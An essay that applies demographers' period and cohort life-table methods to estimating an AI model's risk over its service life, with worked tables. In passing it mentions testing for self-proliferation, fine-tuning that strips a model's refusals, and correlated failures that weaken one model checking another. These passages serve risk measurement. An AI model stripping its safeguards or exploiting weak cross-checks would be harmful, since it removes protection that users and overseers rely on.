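# Period and cohort measures of AI risk: can a test of today's model stand in for the risk over its whole service life?

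## How period and cohort life tables work, and how AI models are tested

Period and cohort measures are two ways to summarize a risk that changes with age. Demographers developed both for human mortality. A period measure combines one year's death rates at every age into a single figure. A cohort measure follows the people born in one year until all of them have died. Both methods yield a life expectancy, and the two results can differ by most of a decade for the same country and birth year.

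A company trains an AI model and tests it for dangerous abilities around the time of release. People then use the model for months or years, while the tools, safeguards and users change. Can the test result stand in for the risk over that whole time? Demographers have a precise version of this question. They ask when the death rates of one year describe the life of a generation, and they have a good deal of data to help answer it.

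### A period life table, step by step

A life table starts from death rates, one for each age. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives the recipe in its guide to the national life tables. For each age, ONS statisticians divide the deaths over three years by the mid-year population of that age over the same years. They use three years so that one bad flu winter does not distort the result. The division gives a rate, m, which they convert into q, the probability that a person who has just reached a given age will die before the next birthday:

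q = 2m / (2 + m)

m and q differ slightly because m is the number of deaths per person alive in the middle of the year, when some of those alive at the start have already died. For British men aged 65, ONS's *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2021–2023 give an m of 0.012625 and a q of 0.012545, or about one death for every 80 men.

The table starts with 100,000 imaginary births. Multiplying them by the death rate at age zero gives the number of deaths before the first birthday, and subtracting those deaths gives the number who reach age one. The calculation repeats at each later age, using that age's death rate and the remaining survivors. With the 2021–2023 rates for males, 452 of the 100,000 die before their first birthday. Of the 99,548 left, about 24 die at age one. At 65 there are 85,769 left, and at 90 there are 20,761. ONS ends the table at 110 by assuming that nobody lives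 longer.

Life expectancy is then the total number of years that all 100,000 lived, divided by 100,000. Each person adds one year to the total for every year of age they survive, and half a year on average for the year in which they die. The exception is infancy, which ONS calculates separately because deaths cluster early. For 2021–2023, life expectancy at birth is 78.82 years for boys and 82.77 for girls.

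That table doesn't follow any real boy through life. For age 80, it uses the death rate of men who were 80 in 2021–2023, but a boy born in 2022 turns 80 in 2102. Wilmoth's *On the relationship between period and cohort mortality* (2005) describes the group in the table as a synthetic cohort, an imaginary group that lives its whole life under the conditions of one period. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) explains that this assumes the death rate of fifty-year-olds this year is a good proxy for the death rate this year's newborns will have at fifty.

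### The cohort table for the same people

A cohort table uses the same arithmetic as a period table but different death rates. In its explainer on the two measures, ONS uses the example of a person aged 65 in 2020. The period calculation uses the 2020 death rates for ages 65, 66, 67 and so on. The cohort calculation uses the rate for age 65 in 2020, for age 66 in 2021 and for age 67 in 2022, because those are the years in which the person reaches those ages.

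The table below shows how changing death rates affect a group of 100,000 men aged 65. The period columns use the actual UK rates for 2021–2023. The cohort columns are illustrative and assume that the death rate at every age falls by 1.1 per cent a year, the long-run pace that ONS assumes at most ages.

| Age | Period: death rate | Period: men alive | Cohort: death rate | Cohort: men alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
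| 65 | 0.012545 | 100,000 | 0.012545 | 100,000 |
| 66 | 0.013886 | 98,746 | 0.013733 | 98,746 |
| 67 | 0.015413 | 97,374 | 0.015076 | 97,389 |
| 68 | | 95,873 | | 95,921 |

After three years the cohort table has only 48 more men alive than the period table. But the yearly reductions compound, so when these men are 90, twenty-five years on, their death rate is about 24 per cent lower than in the period table.

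The size of the gap between period and cohort results depends on which statistic is taken from the table. The ONS guide to interpreting its projected tables gives a man aged 50 in 2024 another 31.59 years by the period method and 33.74 by the cohort method, a difference of about two years. For a woman aged 30 in 2024, the guide puts the chance of reaching 100 at 3.1 per cent by the period method and 11.7 per cent by the cohort method, nearly four times as high. That chance depends heavily on death rates at very old ages, which have the longest time to fall before they apply to her.

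### The Lexis diagram

Demographers plot death rates on a Lexis diagram, a grid with calendar time along the bottom and age up the side. Each cell holds the death rate for one age in one year. In the version that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, uses to explain its projections, each column is a period, each row is an age, and each diagonal is a cohort, since people get one year older each year. The period table for 2020 uses the rates in the 2020 column. To build the cohort table for people born in 2020, one starts at the bottom of that column and moves up diagonally.

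A chart of yearly changes in death rates in England and Wales, reproduced by Our World in Data, shows both kinds of mark. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza appear as vertical streaks because they affected many ages at once. A diagonal line starts in 1918 because people born during the pandemic had a higher risk of death all their lives than people born just before or after it. The encyclopedia entry *Lexis Diagram* notes that the vertical axis can show time since any event, such as a marriage or a first child, rather than time since birth.

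In symbols, write μ(a, t) for the death rate at age a in year t. Canudas-Romo and Schoen (2005), in *Age-specific contributions to changes in the period and cohort life expectancy*, give the probability of surviving from birth to age A in both tables. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

- Period table for year t: exp(−∫ μ(a, t) da), with a running from 0 to A
- Cohort born in year t: exp(−∫ μ(a, t + a) da), with a running from 0 to A

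The whole difference between the measures is the "+ a" in the cohort formula. If the death rate at each age never changes from one year to the next, then μ(a, t + a) equals μ(a, t) and the two tables are the same. ONS states this as the condition for agreement and calls it "an extremely unlikely scenario". (Strictly, rises at some ages could also cancel falls at others, but only by luck.)

Death rates rise with age in every human population, but however steep the rise, the period and cohort measures agree unless the rate at a given age changes over calendar time. *Understanding bias when estimating life expectancy from age at death* tests this with simulations based on Morquio syndrome A, a rare inherited disease. The period method showed no bias when life expectancy stayed constant, but its estimates were substantially too low in every scenario where survival improved.

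### How far apart the two measures lie

For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, ONS puts the gap between period and cohort life expectancy at birth at around 8 to 10 years. The period figure for babies born in 1950 underestimated their average lifespan by about that much. The newest ONS figures, published in May 2026, show a somewhat smaller gap for the whole UK. Girls born in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2. For boys the figures are 79.4 and 86.9.

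The period figure is lower here because mortality has been falling, and the hypothetical cohort of the period table "is deprived of future mortality improvement" (Goldstein 2006, *Found in Translation?*). If death rates were rising, the period figure would be too high.

Sudden changes can make period life expectancy too high or too low. Goldstein retells a thought experiment by the demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney, in which everybody takes a pill on 1 January that postpones death by three months. Nobody dies until April, so the year's death rates drop by about a quarter and period life expectancy jumps by several years, though the pill has added only three months to each life. The following year, period life expectancy falls to three months above its old level.

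The United Nations estimated that global life expectancy fell by 1.74 years between 2019 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks*, Heuveline (2023) points out that newborns of 2021 would lose 1.74 years only if pandemic death rates lasted for their whole lives. Heuveline prefers to read the figure as a measure of how prematurely the people who died in 2021 had died. On that reading the figure is sound, but it doesn't predict how long the living will survive.

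The disagreement can also be expressed in calendar time. Canudas-Romo and Schoen use "gap" for the difference between period and cohort life expectancy in a given year, and "lag" for the number of years period life expectancy takes to reach that cohort figure. If period life expectancy rises by the same amount each year, the lag is the gap divided by that amount. For example, a gap of 8 years and a yearly rise of 0.2 years give a lag of 40 years.

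Goldstein and Wachter, demographers at Princeton and Berkeley, measured the lag for industrialised countries in the mid-2000s. They found that current period life expectancy applied to cohorts born some 40 to 50 years earlier, so the period figure matched a real generation that was already in middle age. The lag also changes over time. In an earlier abstract, *The Relationship between Period and Cohort Life Expectancy* (2004), they put it at only 10 or 20 years a century before and expected it to reach 60 or 70 years a century later.

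### Why cohort tables need projections

ONS regards the cohort figure as the more appropriate measure of how long a person can expect to live, but nobody can complete a cohort table from observed deaths until the whole cohort has died. Until then, statisticians must fill in the missing part of the diagonal with assumed death rates.

ONS calls the results "projections and not forecasts", meaning that they show what would happen if certain assumptions held rather than predict what will happen. It expects those assumptions to prove wrong to some extent. Its statisticians estimate how fast mortality is currently improving at each age, then assume that these rates converge over 25 years to a long-term rate, which they set with the help of expert judgement. In the 2026 release, the long-term rate is 1.1 per cent a year for ages up to 90. ONS also publishes a high variant with 1.9 per cent and a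 low variant with 0.5 per cent.

Cohort life expectancy depends heavily on which variant is used. For girls born in 2024, it is 94.0 years under the high variant and 87.1 under the low one. That 6.9-year spread is as wide as the gap between the main cohort figure and the period figure. Even the low variant is nearly four years above the period figure of 83.3, so on these assumptions the cohort figure is fairly sure to be higher, but how much higher is uncertain.

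The assumptions also change. For the projections that start from 2022, ONS cut its assumed long-term rate of improvement from 1.2 to 1.1 per cent. *2022-based population projections*, from the Government Actuary's Department (GAD), explains that ONS did this because actual improvement had fallen short of the old assumption for more than ten years. A change like this also alters cohort life expectancies for people born decades ago. ONS warns that these figures vary from one projection to the next because some members of those cohorts are still alive.

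*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) gives some idea of how good such extrapolations are. The study covers 23 rich countries, where the last cohort that could be treated as fully observed was born in 1938. It uses six forecasting methods to complete the tables for people born from 1939 to 2000. In the leading country for each birth year, cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938. All six methods predicted a slower rise for the later cohorts, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year.

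They then ran five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans were already known. The well-established Lee–Carter method underestimated lifespans in the leading countries by 2.37 years on average, while the newer CP-Splines method was off by only 0.36 years. So a projection can be quite accurate, but the choice of method alone can change the result by a couple of years, and without a completed cohort for comparison, one would not know which method to trust.

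This is why both measures are still used. Official life tables for past years are generally period tables, because they use deaths that have already happened and allow fair comparisons between countries and over time. The ONS warns that its own *National life tables* (2025) "do not give a true estimate" of how long someone can expect to live. For decisions about the future, such as when to raise the State Pension age, the UK government uses cohort projections. Wilmoth distinguishes measures of when an event happens, such as life expectancy, from measures of how often an event happens, such as the number of children per woman.

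### How developers and outside evaluators test an AI model

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training. A model is frozen when its weights no longer change. Every user then gets the same weights, even if the software around the model differs. If the developer trains the model further and releases new weights, the result is a new model, even if the product keeps its name.

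A release test is an evaluation of a frozen model at or just before its release. The tests that matter most for severe harm look for dangerous capabilities, meaning what the model could do in the wrong hands or on its own. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, surveys the existing kinds. Some are question sets that test for hazardous knowledge. Others test skill at cyberattacks or "self-proliferation", roughly a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself. The research organisation METR gives AI agents realistic tasks to complete on their own. Developers publish their own results in documents called system cards, which include what their "red teams" found by deliberately attacking the model. *FUSE* objects that such results are separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile of a model.

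Developers do much of this testing themselves but increasingly rely on outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. They propose three levels to describe an evaluator's access and information. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, and learns almost nothing about how the developer built the model. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's internals and has comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

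A test result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails on a bare question may succeed with a search engine, a better-worded request and ten attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers or users make to get a model to show the most it can do. Under one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), testers use the highest capability settings and the best scaffolds available (a scaffold is software that runs a model repeatedly, passes it tools and keeps track of its work). They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, since a refusal would hide the model's ability. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers should also try fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose.

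Many of the same techniques go by another name when the point is to make a model more useful. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call them post-training enhancements: techniques that people apply after the initial training to improve what a system can do. They sort them into five types:

- tool use, such as giving the model a web browser
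- prompting methods, which means better ways of wording the request
- scaffolding
- solution selection, where the model produces many answers and some procedure picks the best
- data generation, which produces better material for further training

Fine-tuning only partly belongs with these, because it changes the weights. A fine-tuned copy is strictly no longer the frozen model that was tested, though it inherits nearly everything from it.

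The word "post-training" can be confusing here because developers also use it for a stage before release, when they refine a newly trained model for particular tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from this kind of refinement. A release test covers whatever the developer did to the model before the test. It can also cover any existing enhancement that the testers think to try, but enhancements that people invent later can still work on the same frozen weights.

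## What the two measures become when the subject is an AI model

Applying the life-table method to AI models requires an analogy. Published evaluations of AI models do not appear to refer to period and cohort measures, although several recent papers use hazard rates, which come from the same branch of statistics. A birth cohort corresponds to a model generation, a set of model weights released at about the same time. The model's age is the time since people began to use it, and its service life lasts until nobody can run it any more. The events counted are harms instead of deaths, such as cyberattacks that succeeded with the model's help.

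Frozen weights don't wear out as a human body does, so if a model causes more harm per task at six months than it did when new, the tools, users, safeguards or tasks must have changed. "Age" here is shorthand for everything that tends to happen around a model as the months pass. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, also holds that risk is not a fixed property of a model on its own and may change with the conditions of deployment.

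### Hazard, exposure and the release test

The arithmetic needs two quantities:

- h(a, c) is the hazard rate: the expected number of harmful events per unit of use, for the generation that came out at date c, when it is a quarters old.
- n(a, c) is the exposure: how much people use that generation at that age, for example in millions of tasks per quarter.

Multiplying them gives the number of harmful events to expect from that generation in that quarter. A model with a hazard of 0.02 events per million tasks and 50 million tasks in the quarter has one expected event. The measures then look like this:

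- Cohort total for the generation of date c: Σ h(a, c) × n(a, c), over every age a in its service life
- Period total at date t: Σ h(a, t − a) × n(a, t − a), over the ages of all generations in service at t
- Release test for the generation of date c: h(0, c)

The "t − a" is there because a model that is a quarters old at date t came out at date t − a. In plain words, the cohort total is the harm to expect from one generation over its whole service life, and the period total is the harm to expect this quarter from every model in service. (A demographer would go one step further and take out the effect of cohort size, by applying today's rates at each age to one generation's planned use. When every generation gets the same use, as in the examples below, the result is identical.)

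A release test covers one cell of the period table, the bottom one in the column for the release date. This is also the first cell on that generation's diagonal. Canudas-Romo and Schoen note that the death rate at one exact age and moment is the same in period and cohort tables, and Wilmoth uses this identity to link the two. So a good release test can be accurate about its own cell, but problems arise when somebody uses that cell in place of all the others.

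With people, the same extrapolation gives absurd results. If the UK death rate for boys under one applied at every age, men would live about 220 years on average, rather than 79.

Release tests usually don't measure h(0, c) directly. They produce scores, and converting a score into a number of harmful events per million tasks requires assumptions about who will use the model and for what. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that the workload in the field differs from the one tested. It concludes that earlier claims do not all lapse on the day of deployment, but that none of them is "self-renewing". The examples below generously assume that the test measures h(0, c) correctly.

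The unit of use also needs care, because AI researchers already apply hazard rates to other units. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the length of a task. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, the tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third as long as the tasks it completes half the time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses steps within an episode, up to a maximum of 20. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds up a hazard per step over an agent's whole run, so longer autonomous runs carry more risk.

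These clocks are all separate from the model's age, but they interact with it. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful action at every step, and users give it 100-step tasks at release and 1,000-step tasks a year later. The hazard per step stays the same, but the hazard per task rises tenfold. An evaluator who measures use in steps would call this a rise in exposure, while one who measures it in tasks would call it a rise in hazard with age. Both get the same lifetime total if each uses one unit throughout.

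Counting events also gives a leaked password the same weight as a citywide blackout. *CENTRY* avoids this by defining risk as the expected magnitude of harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also reduces the magnitude by the chance that somebody detects the harm in time and repairs it. With an 80 per cent chance of detection and a 90 per cent chance of repair after detection, 28 per cent of the harm remains. Either weighting would add one more factor to each cell in the formulas. The examples leave this factor out.

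### A worked example with three quarters of service

A hypothetical developer releases one model generation every quarter. Each generation stays in service for three quarters and gets one unit of use in each. Its hazard rate is 1 in the quarter of release, 2 in the next quarter and 3 in the last. The rate could be in any unit, such as events per hundred million tasks.

Each generation causes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 expected events over its life. Once three generations have been released, a new model, a one-quarter-old model and a two-quarter-old model are all in service on any one date, so the period total is also 6. A tester who measures the newest model at release and assumes its rate will hold for three quarters gets 1 × 3 = 3, half the true figure.

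Now suppose each generation is more dangerous than the last, with rates 1.5 times as high at every age. The table shows three generations by calendar quarter.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Cohort total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | | 6 |
| Generation 2 | | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | | 9 |
| Generation 3 | | | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 13.5 |

When generation 3 comes out, the quarter 3 column gives a period total of 3 + 3 + 2.25 = 8.25. That is about 39 per cent below the 13.5 events that generation 3 will cause, because the two older models in the column come from safer generations. Carrying the release rate forward gives 2.25 × 3 = 6.75.

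Generations could also get safer. If each generation had two-thirds of the previous one's rates, the period total would be too high, just as period death rates are too high for people born while mortality is falling.

| Change from one generation to the next | Generation 3's cohort total | Period total at its release | Release rate × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.5 times the last | 13.5 | 8.25 | 6.75 |
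| Two-thirds of the last | 2.67 | 4.78 | 1.33 |

The release figure is exactly half the cohort total in every row because it misses the climb in hazard from 1 to 3 within each generation. Changes between generations don't affect its accuracy, since the test measures the generation in question. The period total covers all three ages, so it allows for the climb, but it takes the older ages from other models. The two measures therefore have different sources of error, and neither is always closer to the truth. If the hazard had been the same at every age and had risen by half with each generation, the release figure would have been right and the period total too low.

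### When the figures agree

The period total equals the cohort total when the hazard rate multiplied by the amount of use at each age is the same for every generation. This is true if both factors stay the same, or if a newer generation has half the hazard rate and twice the use at each age.

For the release test, it helps to write the cohort total as a product:

cohort total = h(0, c) × N × A

N is the total use over the service life. A is the average hazard over the service life, weighted by each quarter's use, divided by the hazard at release. In the example, N is 3 and A is 2. A tester who knows only h(0, c) has only the first factor. To calculate the lifetime total, the tester also needs a forecast of use, and the hazard must either stay constant with age, which makes A equal to 1, or change with age in a known way.

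The developer could take an age pattern from earlier generations, roughly as a demographer would. If it knows from generation 1 that rates rise in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, it can multiply generation 3's release figure of 6.75 by 2 and get the correct 13.5. But it has to follow one generation through time to learn this. If it compares models of different ages in quarter 3 instead, the rates by age are 2.25, 3 and 3, and A appears to be only about 1.22 instead of 2. Old models look hardly worse than new ones because they started from a lower level. The information from generation 1 also arrives late, because that generation finishes its service only in the quarter when generation 3 comes out.

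Even a known pattern can fail if something changes for all models at once. In the earlier case, every generation has rates of 1, 2 and 3. If a new agent tool published in quarter 4 doubles the hazard of every model in service from then on, generation 3, new in quarter 3, goes through rates of 1, 4 and 6, for a total of 11. In quarter 3, the period total was 6, and the release figure was 3, or 6 with a perfect correction for age. Seeing the difference in quarter 3 would have required a forecast, because no measurement taken then could have shown it.

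The forecast of use matters about as much. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, a model whose use grows from 1 to 2 to 4 units causes 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 expected events. The same total use in the opposite order, 4 then 2 then 1, causes 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, because the hazard rises with age and more of the use comes early.

Cancer statistics show how much exposure can matter. Ahmad, Ormiston-Smith and Sasieni (2015), in *Trends in the lifetime risk of developing cancer in Great Britain*, put the lifetime risk at 38.5 per cent for men born in 1930 and 53.5 per cent for men born in 1960. They also calculated the risk up to the 85th birthday assuming that nobody dies of anything else first, and that rose only from 46.6 to 49.8 per cent. Most of the increase in lifetime risk came from men living longer, and so spending more years at ages when cancer is common. Similarly, an AI model that stays in service twice as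 long as its developer planned would have a higher lifetime risk, even if its hazard at each age stayed the same.

The same study compares the period and cohort methods. The lifetime risk calculated from 2010 rates matches the cohort figure for men born in 1939, who were already 71, but is too low for younger men. Men born in 1960 were about 51 when the data ended, so most of their lifetime risk had to be extrapolated. Ahmad and colleagues varied the assumptions and got 54 estimates for each birth year and sex. All 54 put the lifetime risk for men born in 1960 above 50 per cent, so the conclusion did not depend on one set of assumptions. But they had more than thirty years of cancer records to extrapolate from, and no AI model has existed for anywhere near that long.

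### The chance of a single catastrophe

An expected total makes sense for harms that can happen many times. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, or that would end the model's service, the useful figure is the probability that it happens at all:

probability of at least one event = 1 − exp(−total)

This is the life-table survival formula, rearranged to give the chance of a catastrophe instead of the chance of survival. The chance of getting through one small unit of use without a catastrophe is about 1 minus the hazard. The chance of getting through the whole service life is the product of these chances, which is very nearly exp(−total hazard) because each factor is close to 1.

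For small totals, the formula gives a probability almost equal to the total. If the units in the worked example are thousandths, generation 3 has a total of 0.0135 and a lifetime probability of 1.34 per cent, about twice the 0.67 per cent that the release figure of 0.00675 gives. If the units are tenths, the totals are 1.35 and 0.675, and the probabilities are 74 and 49 per cent. The ratio between the probabilities is smaller here because a probability cannot go above 100 per cent.

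Epidemiologists sometimes confuse the two figures. *What is the lifetime risk of developing cancer?* (Sasieni, Shelton and colleagues, 2011) explains that the usual "lifetime risk" of cancer is the average number of cancers per person, and some people get more than one. In the paper's Scottish data, adding up the yearly rates to age 84 gave 70 per cent for men and 51 per cent for women. Converting these sums to probabilities lowered them to 50 and 40 per cent. Counting only first cancers and allowing for deaths from other causes gave lifetime risks of 40 and 38 per cent.

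A developer may withdraw an AI model before the harmful event would have occurred, just as a person may die of another cause first. The formulas account for this through exposure, since use falls to zero on withdrawal, but they do so correctly only if the forecast of use includes the chance of early withdrawal. Sasieni and colleagues also warn that converting a total to a probability is valid only if each individual can have at most one event. For AI, the hazard in the formula should therefore be the rate of first catastrophes. Adding up minor incidents and putting the sum into the exponential would not give the probability of a major one.

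The multiplication step assumes independence, meaning that completing one task without a catastrophe is no evidence about the next. This is doubtful because all copies of a frozen model share their weights. For a total of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 39 per cent. But the 0.5 might be an average over two equally likely cases, one in which the model has a hidden flaw and the true total is 1, and one in which it has no flaw and the true total is 0. The probability of at least one catastrophe would then be half of 63 per cent, or about 32 per cent. The expected number of catastrophes would still be 0.5, but they would cluster, so there would often be none and sometimes several.

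A shared flaw makes the formula overstate the chance of at least one event and understate how bad things get if there is one. A long stretch of use without trouble is evidence against such a flaw, so a reasonable observer would lower the estimated hazard even though the model hasn't changed. Demographers know a related effect, in which the frailest members of a cohort die early and the survivors look healthier than the cohort did at the start.

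### How many events, and when they happen

Wilmoth uses "quantum" for how much of an event occurs and "tempo" for when in life it occurs. Deaths vary only in tempo, because everyone dies exactly once.

Most of the harms that worry AI evaluators can happen more than once. Helping with one fraud doesn't remove a model from service, so it can help with another the next day. These harms are therefore more like births than deaths, and research on fertility is a better guide to them than research on mortality. Demographers have long known that a change in when women have children can look like a change in how many they have.

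In the worked example, suppose that every generation has rates of 1, 2 and 3 for several quarters, and that later generations have rates of 3, 2 and 1. Perhaps attackers now have their software ready on the day of release, and the developer's safeguards catch up later. Each generation is still expected to cause 6 events, but more of them come early in its life.

| | Newest model | One quarter old | Two quarters old | Period total |
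|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| First quarter after | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Second quarter after | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 8 |
| Third quarter after | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

In the second quarter after the switch, the oldest model still follows the old pattern, so its rate is 3, which is 2 more than under the new pattern. No generation causes more than 6 events, but the period total is 8 for two quarters because the late harms of the old generations coincide with the early harms of the new ones. If the switch went in the opposite direction, the total would drop to 4 for two quarters. Wilmoth calls the excess "surplus quantum" and the shortfall "partial quantum".

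The surplus equals the fall in the average age at which harm occurs, multiplied by the number of events per generation. That age falls from 1.33 quarters under the old pattern to 0.67 under the new one. Multiplying the difference of two-thirds of a quarter by 6 events gives the surplus of 4, with 2 in each of two quarters. The release test does much worse. Carried forward over three quarters, it gives 3 events for the last old generation and 9 for the first new one, so lifetime risk appears to triple when it has not changed.

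Real populations show the same thing. In *The quantum and tempo of life-cycle events*, Bongaarts and Feeney (2006) give the example of the United States in the 1950s, when women were having children at younger ages. For most of the decade, the period measure of first births exceeded one per woman, although a woman can have only one first birth. In France, where mothers were getting older, the period fertility rate averaged 1.80 children per woman between 1975 and 1999, but women who were at the main childbearing ages in those years eventually had an average of 2.08.

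Bongaarts and Feeney account for the French gap with a formula that goes back to the demographer Norman Ryder:

period total = cohort total × (1 − r)

Here r is the yearly change in the average age at the event. In France that age rose by 0.125 years per year, so the formula gives 2.08 × 0.875 = 1.82, close to the observed 1.80. The formula assumes that the cohort total is constant and that the timing shifts steadily. Nobody has the data to check either assumption for AI harms, so it is safer to use the formula as a warning that shifts in timing can distort a period measure than to use it to correct the measure.

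Whether the 8 is an error depends on how it is used. Eight harmful events do occur in each of those two quarters, and a team that has to respond to incidents should prepare for eight. Wilmoth makes the same point about births. He argues that the period figure needs no correction as a measure of what is happening to the population now, and that correcting it would introduce a bias. It misleads only as an estimate of one generation's lifetime total. A regulator who saw the total rise from 6 to 8 and concluded that new models were a third more dangerous would be making that mistake.

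Demographers disagree about whether timing distorts mortality figures in the same way as fertility figures. Bongaarts and Feeney hold that it does. Wilmoth rejects this for the level of period life expectancy, arguing that because deaths remove people from the group at risk, the proposed correction mixes past death rates into a measure of present ones. *Tempo and its Tribulations* similarly accepts the adjusted fertility rate as a measure of current conditions but describes the adjusted mortality measures as averages over the recent past. The dispute hardly matters for repeatable AI harms, since these follow the fertility pattern, but it would matter for a catastrophe that takes the model out of service.

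Some harms can recur, but a first serious incident may change the chance of a second. The developer may tighten its safeguards, which would make a second less likely, or other people may learn the method, which would make it more likely. Demographers handle this problem by calculating separate rates for first births, second births and so on, with the rate for second births counting only women who already have one child. An incident register could separate first and later incidents of each kind in the same way, if there were enough of them.

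### Few generations, shared failures and missing events

A national life table has people at every age in every year, but for AI models most combinations of age and date are empty. Suppose the developer in the example releases a generation every two quarters rather than every quarter, with the same rates of 1, 2 and 3. In one quarter a new model and a two-quarter-old model are in service together, and the period total is 4. In the next quarter only a one-quarter-old model is in service, and the total is 2. The total keeps alternating between 4 and 2, although every generation causes the same 6 events. Averaging over the release cycle gives 3 events per quarter, and multiplying by the two quarters between releases gives 6 again. Real release dates are irregular, so the average would be rougher.

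Small numbers also weaken any age pattern borrowed from past models. The pattern is based only on generations that have finished their service, so one unusual generation can dominate the result. Recording many millions of tasks doesn't solve this, because they all ran on the same few sets of weights.

Different models may not fail independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses evidence that models that share components are more likely to have correlated outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote code for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs by different models failed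 the same tests far more often than they would have if they failed independently, and a majority vote among five of them captured less than half of the expected gain in reliability. The paper also reports that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured excess agreement between models can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for how often independent models would agree. Two models may fail the same question because they share a defect or because the question is hard for everyone. This is a fair objection to claims about why models agree, but it is less reassuring to someone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, since both fail together in either case.

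This problem affects probabilities but not expected totals, because expectations add up whether or not the events are linked. Suppose three models in service each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure this quarter. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 27 per cent and the chance of all three is 0.1 per cent. If they share a single cause, both chances are 10 per cent. The shared cause makes a quarter with no failures more likely and a quarter with three failures much more likely, but the expected total for the period is 0.3 failures in both cases.

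The worst gap in the data is for catastrophes that have never happened. Demographers can estimate death rates because people die at every age. For an event that has never occurred, every cell of the table is blank, and the formulas only show how the rates would combine if we had them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes the base rates for harmful agent actions as thin and unstable, and adds that adversaries actively work to make any historical estimate wrong. The paper therefore advises against the methods banks use for loan defaults, which rely on stable default rates for each grade of borrower, and considers the methods for operational losses closer to right.

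The lack of an absolute rate limits the analogy, but one can still ask whether a model's hazard is likely to be higher or lower at one year than at release, and by what factor. The product formula separates uncertainty about h(0, c) from uncertainty about A, so evidence on minor incidents might inform A even when it is little help in estimating the level of catastrophic risk. This assumes that minor and major harms change with age in roughly the same proportion, which could easily be false.

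### Which models belong to one generation?

A person has one date of birth, but an AI model may have dozens of descendants, and somebody has to decide whether each is the same model at a later age or a new one at age zero. Developers and users produce descendants through fine-tuning, merging the weights of several models, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

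Whether a fine-tuned copy counts as part of its base model's generation or as its own can change the cohort total a great deal. Suppose a base model has rates of 1, 2 and 3 in its first three quarters, and one quarter after its release somebody publishes a fine-tuned copy with its protections removed. The copy has a rate of 4 in each of the next two quarters and gets as much use as the original. If the copy belongs to the base model's generation, that generation's total is 6 + 8 = 14, while the original release test, carried forward, gave 3. If the copy is its own generation, the totals are 6 and 8. A release test of the copy would have correctly given 8, but quite possibly nobody ran one. The period totals are the same either way because each model in service counts once, which is a practical advantage for anyone who assesses all deployed models on a fixed date.

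Biological family trees are a partial analogy for how AI models descend from one another. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a tree with a pretrained model at the root, in which every later model has exactly one parent. This definition assumes that the records include every intermediate model, and it cannot represent a merged model with two parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined licence, language and task as inherited traits across two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Parent and child often have the same trait. When a trait changes, the changes between any two values are overwhelmingly in one direction.

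Researchers can sometimes recover a model's ancestry from its outputs alone. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and twelve models that other developers had made by training those two further. All twelve still showed the statistical trace of the distillation. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) tested a method for image models, and its success depended on how much the descendant had changed. The method matched eight lightly modified descendants to the right base model in 551 of 576 test sets. For five models heavily fine-tuned towards a distinct visual style, it succeeded in 1 of 360.

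A better criterion for risk than ancestry, though, is whether the descendant has about the same hazard as its parent. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals could raise the hazard several times over while leaving nearly all of the weights unchanged. A heavy change of visual style might not affect the hazard. In either case, a trace of the parent in the outputs does not show whether the hazard has changed.

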